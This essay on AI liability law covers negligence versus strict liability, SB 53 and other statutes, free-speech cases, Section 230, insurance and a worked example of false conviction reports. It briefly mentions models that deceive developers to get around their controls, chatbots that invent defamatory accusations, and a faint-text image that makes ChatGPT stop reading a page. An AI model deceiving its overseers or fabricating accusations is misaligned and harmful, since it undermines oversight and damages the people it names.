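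Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model does without rewarding it for the benefits to others. A model that finds flaws in software will help some criminals, but it may help hospitals and banks even more by finding the flaws first. A developer that had to pay for every attack might keep the model to itself. In a negligence case, a jury can weigh the benefits to others. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help plainly is, but the ability to find faults in complicated code may or may not be. Product liability may not cover a stolen model or one that the developer uses only internally.

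Weil argues that negligence law makes developers liable only if they skipped a reasonable precaution, so it doesn't cover dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites an English case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket there created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, and a jury would probably have little sympathy for a developer whose defence was that its model's behaviour was unpredictable.

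His argument about bankruptcy is weaker. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose between three safety programmes that differ in cost and in how much risk remains. The last column below adds each programme's cost to what the developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total |
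|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a developer that faces strict liability will choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives it an incentive to do more, because a careful developer may owe nothing. That is true if a jury would accept the advanced programme as careful enough, since the developer would then spend $50 million and expect no liability, which is less than $60 million. But if the jury would require the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to choose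 the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. On these numbers, negligence can lead the developer to choose the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence. He adds that a developer that has already caused a disaster but has not yet lost in court has little left to lose, and might take even greater risks to try to earn its way out. Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers, since its own test results may become evidence against it. This is worrying because the few companies that build the most powerful models also know the most about them. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous abilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone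 is hurt.

### Fines without a victim

Several governments have begun to impose liability without proof of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This includes the risk that a model will itself do something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a developer fails to publish its framework, report an incident or follow its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without showing that anyone was harmed.

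The law therefore punishes broken promises more than danger. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it faces no fine, even if its next release is reckless. The reporting rules also leave out some near misses. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, whether or not anyone is hurt. But they must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury.

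New York came closer to making the creation of danger an offence. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, which has no such ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An audit can catch a developer that claims to follow its framework but doesn't.

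The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose to the public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or carelessly up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

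The size of the maximum fine matters a great deal. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer saves $40 million by choosing the basic programme over the advanced one, which adds $1 billion in expected harm to the public. A single $1 million fine would not change that choice, although bad publicity might. A company with revenue of $30 billion could face a European fine of $900 million, which would be large enough to change it.

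### Is there anyone else to enforce the rules?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government agency could adapt quickly enough to AI. He would let the government license competing private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers who chose to join would be protected from tort suits by people injured when users misused their models. The public would give up little where the harm would bankrupt the developer anyway, because the threat of a lawsuit was already too weak. It would give up far more in cases of ordinary fraud, where a large developer could pay in full.

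Private lawsuits would not depend on an official who may be busy, friendly with the industry or short of staff, but it would be hard to find anyone to bring them. If a court divided the $1 million of expected harm in the earlier example among a city's eight million residents, each would get 12.5 cents. Nobody would sue for that, and mailing the notices for a class action would cost more than the whole award. Adar and Perry rightly say that most people exposed to a risk never learn of it. This reassures courts that worry about a flood of claims, but it also means that few careless developers would be sued. In American federal courts, a resident who complained only of the past risk would also probably lack standing to claim damages.

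A few people and companies face more than a tiny share of the danger, and they could seek a remedy without a general rule that creating a danger is enough for liability. Someone whose name and address appear in an attack plan that a chatbot wrote could reasonably ask a judge to order the developer to stop the chatbot from producing such plans about her. The water company could recover what it spent on searching its systems, if courts treated that expense the way California courts treat the cost of medical monitoring.

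For everyone else, a legislature could let a private person enforce the public's claim. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows of a fraud on the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The Supreme Court has accepted that this person has standing because the claim is the government's. A laboratory's own staff are best placed to know that it skipped its tests. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but only the attorney general can seek the fine. If employees could sue when the attorney general did nothing, and keep a share of the penalty, they could act on what they know without having to claim that anyone had been hurt.

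## What would such rules cost, and how could they be limited?

A lawsuit over a chatbot's answer or a fake picture might threaten free speech, though a laboratory employee's lawsuit over skipped safety tests would not. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what legislatures can do about words and images. Claims without proof of damage can also make companies overcautious, deter insurers and attract people who sue only to get a settlement. Each of these problems has a proposed remedy, but some remedies have drawbacks of their own.

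### A lie about a medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. The Stolen Valor Act made it a federal crime to falsely claim such a medal, even if the lie gained the liar nothing and hurt no one. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three.

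Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, concluded that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. Earlier opinions had called falsehoods worthless, but only in cases about defamation, fraud or some other recognised harm. He thought true speech was the right answer to Alvarez, whom people had already ridiculed online. Justice Breyer, joined by one other justice, would have allowed more regulation, but he pointed out that laws against lying nearly always have limits. Some require proof of specific harm to an identifiable victim, and others cover only lies that are especially likely to do harm. He gave the example of libel, which concerns statements of a kind that damage a reputation.

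The decision therefore leaves room to presume harm. A chatbot's false accusation of fraud names a victim and is the kind of statement that can damage a person, although the *Gertz* limits on presumed damages would still apply. A law that let anyone sue over any false AI statement, such as a wrong date for a battle, would probably fail.

### A deepfake law that any viewer could use

California came close to such a law in 2024 with AB 2839. The statute covered realistic deepfakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, if they were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Anyone who received one could sue the person who had posted or reposted it for an injunction, damages and legal fees. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law, and the satirical site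 The Babylon Bee joined him.

Judge Mendez struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes can mislead voters and that California had a compelling interest in preventing this. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored flattering ones, and it protected parody only with a disclaimer. He thought the law differed from defamation most in letting almost anybody sue, which created a "real risk" of malicious lawsuits. He suggested that the state could limit claims to candidates whom a falsehood had harmed, or cover only checkable falsehoods about matters such as when and where to vote.

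The common law let a person named in a libel sue without proving harm, so Mendez's statement that tort law reserves claims for people who were actually harmed isn't quite true of libel. The plaintiff still had to be the person named, and a rule on AI outputs can easily keep that requirement, so that the woman in a fake picture could sue but people who looked at it could not.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

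Alvarez spoke his own words, and Kohls used AI to make his own jokes. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify, because no person chose its words. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued Google and Character Technologies, the company that ran the chatbot. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit.

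In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism. In passages quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech" and that she was not prepared to hold that they are. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

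Conway did not decide that chatbot output has no protection. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes the words "at this stage" in her heading. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced, as the Free Speech Center reports, so the argument could have come back later in the case. The two companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar suits first, as *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits* (Nolan, 2026) reports. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it does not bind other judges. It also did not address claims without damage, because a boy had died.

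Users' right to receive information seems the best reason to protect chatbot answers. If fear of liability stops a chatbot from telling someone that a builder has a criminal record, she loses information she asked for. The judge in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI required him to prove actual malice, so at least one court has given a developer the same protection as a newspaper.

### How far Section 230 goes

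Under Section 230, American courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this definition to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users answer questions about their sex and whether they had children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for those questions, because it had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination, but did protect it for comments that users wrote freely.

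If Google's system invents a prosecution of a solar company, Google is at least partly responsible for creating the accusation, so the wording seems to leave it unprotected. With an image editor, the user supplies the photograph and the request, but the company's system generates the nude body, and partial responsibility is enough to lose protection. Protection is most plausible when an AI summary accurately repeats a libel from a page it cites.

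A deployer has a better argument. The tax-software firm could say that its chatbot's accusation against the accountant came from another provider, the developer. If judges agreed, the accountant could sue only the developer. They might disagree if the firm's own instructions had led the chatbot to discuss accountants' records.

Section 230 can also pre-empt a new state law. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Judge Mendez found it entirely pre-empted AB 2655, a companion law aimed at platforms. That ruling concerned what users post, not what a company's own model produces.

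### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer and broke off with an error message instead. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Two of these men had an obvious reason to complain. ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted briber although he had exposed the bribery, and his lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in 2023. It had also invented an accusation of sexual harassment against Turley, an American law professor.

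OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company unblocked it within days. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of blocked names, so it is hard to tell how many remain. A teacher with a David Mayer in her class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the register. One researcher showed that an image containing the name in faint letters made ChatGPT stop, so a website owner could have used the name to keep the chatbot from reading a page.

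Google reacted more broadly in autumn 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that its Gemma model had invented a rape accusation against her. The company removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model, but still let software developers use it.

So far the loss is small, a few names and one website, but companies still have an incentive to suppress true accusations along with false ones. The notice-and-blocking proposal would be safer if the complaint had to identify a particular accusation and the company's duty ended once its system stopped making it. The system could then still answer other questions about the person. Smaller awards would also help, since a company facing a $1,000 claim has less reason to block a whole subject than one facing a $150,000 claim.

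### Insurers and small developers

Most businesses buy general liability insurance, which in the United States usually covers libel and invasion of privacy as well as injuries on the premises. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One applies only to the part of the policy that covers libel and privacy. Other insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI errors.

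The exclusions are optional, and there are no good figures on how many policies contain them. But insurers have a particular reason to fear claims without proof of damage. One faulty update to a popular model could wrong customers of hundreds of insured businesses in the same week, and showing that most of those customers were unharmed would not reduce the amount owed. A cap helps insurers more than almost any other limit because it fixes the most they could have to pay.

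Small developers are the most likely to go without insurance cover. A complaints team that costs $500,000 a year would be a minor expense for Google but might close a firm of ten people. Dickinson (2026) makes this point in *Law Proofing the Future* as part of a general argument that rules written for one technology protect the leading companies, which help to shape them. He thinks that tort, contract and the rest of the general law can deal with AI. His argument is strong against a new statute that applies only to chatbots, but much weaker against letting people use libel law, which has excused claimants from proving damage for more than three centuries.

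If someone complains about an accusation made by a model whose weights are public, the developer can correct its own copy but not the thousands that other people run. Whoever operates the system that produced the accusation should therefore have to correct it. The accused person may then have no remedy if the operator is anonymous or has no money, but making developers pay for copies they cannot control would probably stop all but the richest companies from publishing weights for free.

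### Paying to make a claim go away

A shop with an AI telephone assistant receives a letter demanding $5,000 for an unlawful recording. The shop thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but its lawyer would charge $40,000 to fight the case to the end. Fighting would cost $40,500 on average, so the shop saves money by paying the $5,000. The sender can send the same letter to 500 other shops.

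A requirement to prove damage blocks many such letters, so a rule that drops it needs another safeguard. Giving the shop 14 days to correct the problem before anyone can claim money would take away the letter-writer's income at little loss to honest claimants. An early ruling on whether the wrong was serious, which Australian libel defendants can request, has a similar effect but costs more, because both sides need lawyers to argue it. Legislatures could also let a successful defendant recover its legal fees, though the fear of paying them would deter poor claimants with good cases.

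### Whom jurors blame

A claim may involve a developer, a deployer and a user, and someone has to decide how much each should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how American jurors might do this. The researchers recruited 199 people online and gave each person two of four short stories: a kidnapping scam with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the points again without it.

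In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories (36 per cent) blamed the AI system in at least one story. They gave most of the 97 answers in which it was assigned some fault. In 71 of these 97 (73 per cent), the deployer did not take over all of the AI system's share in the second round, and the victim, the user or both ended up with more. Some of that is arithmetic, since everybody's share grows when one party drops out. But in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent), the victim's or user's share grew by more than this effect explains. One participant first gave the victim 10 points, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. After the AI system dropped out, the same participant gave the victim 25, the deployer 30 and the user 45.

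In a third round, participants learned a rule that made the payout depend on a threshold, such as one under which a victim who bears half the fault gets nothing. An on-screen calculator showed the effect of their choices. Few seemed to change their findings to reach a particular result. Ten of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of a threshold.

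All the participants had university degrees, and each worked alone from a short text, without hearing from lawyers or talking to other jurors. The 97 answers came from only 74 people. Every story involved an accident and a real loss, so the results don't show what jurors would do if a judge told them to presume harm. They do suggest that a company might pay less if it describes its AI system as independent.

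Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users, meaning that the victim can collect the whole sum from either. If a jury puts 70 per cent of a $100,000 loss on a user with no money and 30 per cent on the deployer, the victim can collect $100,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. This doesn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers, they did so without also blaming the user more. The EU's new product liability directive also uses joint liability. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

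If a developer and a deployer are jointly liable for a claim without proof of damage, the claimant should receive the fixed sum, say $1,000, once, not from each company. The companies can then divide the payment according to who could have prevented the wrong. The developer trains the model and builds its general safeguards, while the deployer chooses its task and sees the complaints. A user who deliberately orders a fake nude should bear most of the final cost, but if he can't pay, a company that had no serious safeguard should still have to compensate the victim.

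### Strict liability for injuries, fault for reputation

Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, proposed that businesses in England that use or supply defective AI should be strictly liable for death and personal injury. For harm to reputation, privacy or dignity, businesses would be liable only if they were at fault, unlike under the old law of libel. Soyer and Tettenborn reason that physical injury is more likely than these other harms to ruin someone who has no insurance, and that English law has no general duty to protect people from distress or insult. They also note that data protection law makes companies pay compensation for breaches of duty, not for every leak. They worry that heavy liability in a field with no claims history could make developers uninsurable.

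Their idea of fault is unusual, though. A court would ask whether the AI system's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it in similar circumstances. If so, the business responsible would be liable even if nobody there had been careless. A journalist who accused an accountant of fraud with no source would be negligent, so a developer whose chatbot did the same would be liable. Under that test, Walters would not have needed an expert to say what a careful AI company does.

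The scheme is therefore less protective of developers than it first appears. It would also run alongside existing torts, so an English claimant who met the serious harm threshold from *Lachaux* could still sue for libel without proving fault. Its ranking of interests doesn't settle whether claimants should have to prove damage. Someone whose reputation has suffered often can't prove that she was hurt, as someone with a broken leg always can, so there is a case for requiring her to prove fault but not damage.

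*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues against requiring proof of fault, on the grounds that a company which replaces human judgement with a machine has withdrawn the care that people owe one another. The company should therefore pay for the resulting harm even if the machine is safer on average. One of the article's examples is automated journalism that defames people. The argument supports dropping the fault requirement but not the damage requirement, because it concerns compensation for injuries that the machine causes. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Consultation Paper on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2023) provisionally rejected strict liability for AI. Six months later, the province began to let people sue over fake intimate images without proof of damage, which is consistent with that position if fault and damage are separate questions.

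### Six limits compared

| Limit | Cost it mainly reduces | Its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness threshold | Trivial suits and pressure on speakers | An expensive early dispute about what is serious |
| Notice and a chance to correct | Suits brought for settlement | No payment for harm done before the notice |
| Rebuttable presumption of harm | Payments to people who lost nothing | Companies must keep records of what users read |
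| Cap on the total | Bankruptcy and uninsurable risk | The worst-affected people may get too little |
| Injunction before money | Large awards for innocent errors | Too much blocking if the order is vague |
| Defence for reasonable safeguards | Punishing careful companies | A dispute between experts over what is reasonable |

The presumption is awkward for privacy because a company that can escape payment by showing that nobody read an accusation has a reason to keep its users' conversations for years. A court could instead accept counts of how often an answer appeared, without users' names, and these would be enough in most cases.

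American judges also hesitate to forbid speech before a trial has established that it is unlawful, so an order to stop a false accusation may come much later than in Munich, where the publishers got one within four months of their letter to Google. The notice rule therefore matters more in the United States than in Germany.

The safeguards defence can bring back the problems that defeated Walters's negligence claim. It works better if the company has to prove that its safeguards were reasonable, because the company holds the test results. The defence should also end once the company has been notified of an accusation, because safeguards that still miss it are no longer a good excuse for repeating it.

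### Ten thousand false convictions

In a hypothetical case, a home-repairs website runs a chatbot on a developer's model. A faulty update makes the chatbot give customers false reports of fraud convictions for 10,000 tradespeople. For 7,000 of them, only one customer sees the accusation, while for the rest at least ten do, which makes about 40,000 false answers in all.

Suppose that 2,500 tradespeople each lose a job worth $4,000, a total loss of $10 million, and that 2,000 of them are in the group whose accusations reached ten or more customers. Only 500 of the 2,500 can prove their loss. If every claimant must prove damage, the companies pay $2 million at most. Three other designs give very different results:

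- **A fixed sum.** Everyone accused gets $1,000 without proving harm.
- **A threshold with a presumption.** Courts presume serious harm if at least ten customers saw the accusation, and award $3,000. The website's records disprove harm for 500 of these 3,000 people, because the customers hired them anyway.
- **Notice first.** Anyone accused can get an order to stop. Money, at $5,000 each, is due only if the accusation continues after a warning. Of the 400 people who write in, 40 find it still there after the deadline.

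| Design | Calculation | Total | Harmed people paid | Unharmed people paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of damage | 500 × $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | 0 |
| Fixed sum | 10,000 × $1,000 | $10 million | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Threshold with presumption | 2,500 × $3,000 | $7.5 million | 2,000 | 500 |
| Notice first | 40 × $5,000 | $200,000 | At most 40 | At most 40 |

The fixed sum makes the companies pay exactly as much in total as the tradespeople lost, but three-quarters of the money goes to people who lost nothing, and those who lost $4,000 get a quarter of it back. Compensation goes to the right people much more often under the presumption, although 500 who lost a job because of a single customer get nothing. The presumption works because two-thirds of the people in the widely accused group were harmed. Among the other 7,000, about 7 per cent were harmed, which is far too low a share to presume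 harm.

The totals also affect whether the companies prevent the error. Suppose a faulty update has a 1 in 4 chance of happening in any year, and a check costing $1 million a year would catch it. The check is worth having because the expected harm is $2.5 million a year. A company will skip it if it expects to pay less than $1 million a year in claims, as it would under the notice rule alone ($50,000) or if claimants must prove damage ($500,000). It will buy the check under the presumption ($1,875,000) or the fixed sum ($2.5 million).

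That last figure assumes that everyone claims. The US Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9 per cent in consumer settlements. At that rate, the fixed sum would cost the company $900,000 instead of $10 million, and it would skip the check again. If the statute counted each answer as a separate violation, as Illinois counted each fingerprint scan before 2024, the total could instead reach $40 million, four times the harm.

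The division of liability matters if the website is small. Suppose it has $5 million, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on it and 40 per cent on the developer. The website's share of the fixed sum is $6 million, which is more than it has. If each company owes only its own share, every tradesperson gets $900. With joint liability, the developer covers the missing $1 million and each tradesperson gets the full $1,000, but the website still closes. Capping the website's share at $2 million would keep it open, but either the developer would have to pay $8 million for an error the jury thought was mostly the website's, or each tradesperson would get only $600.
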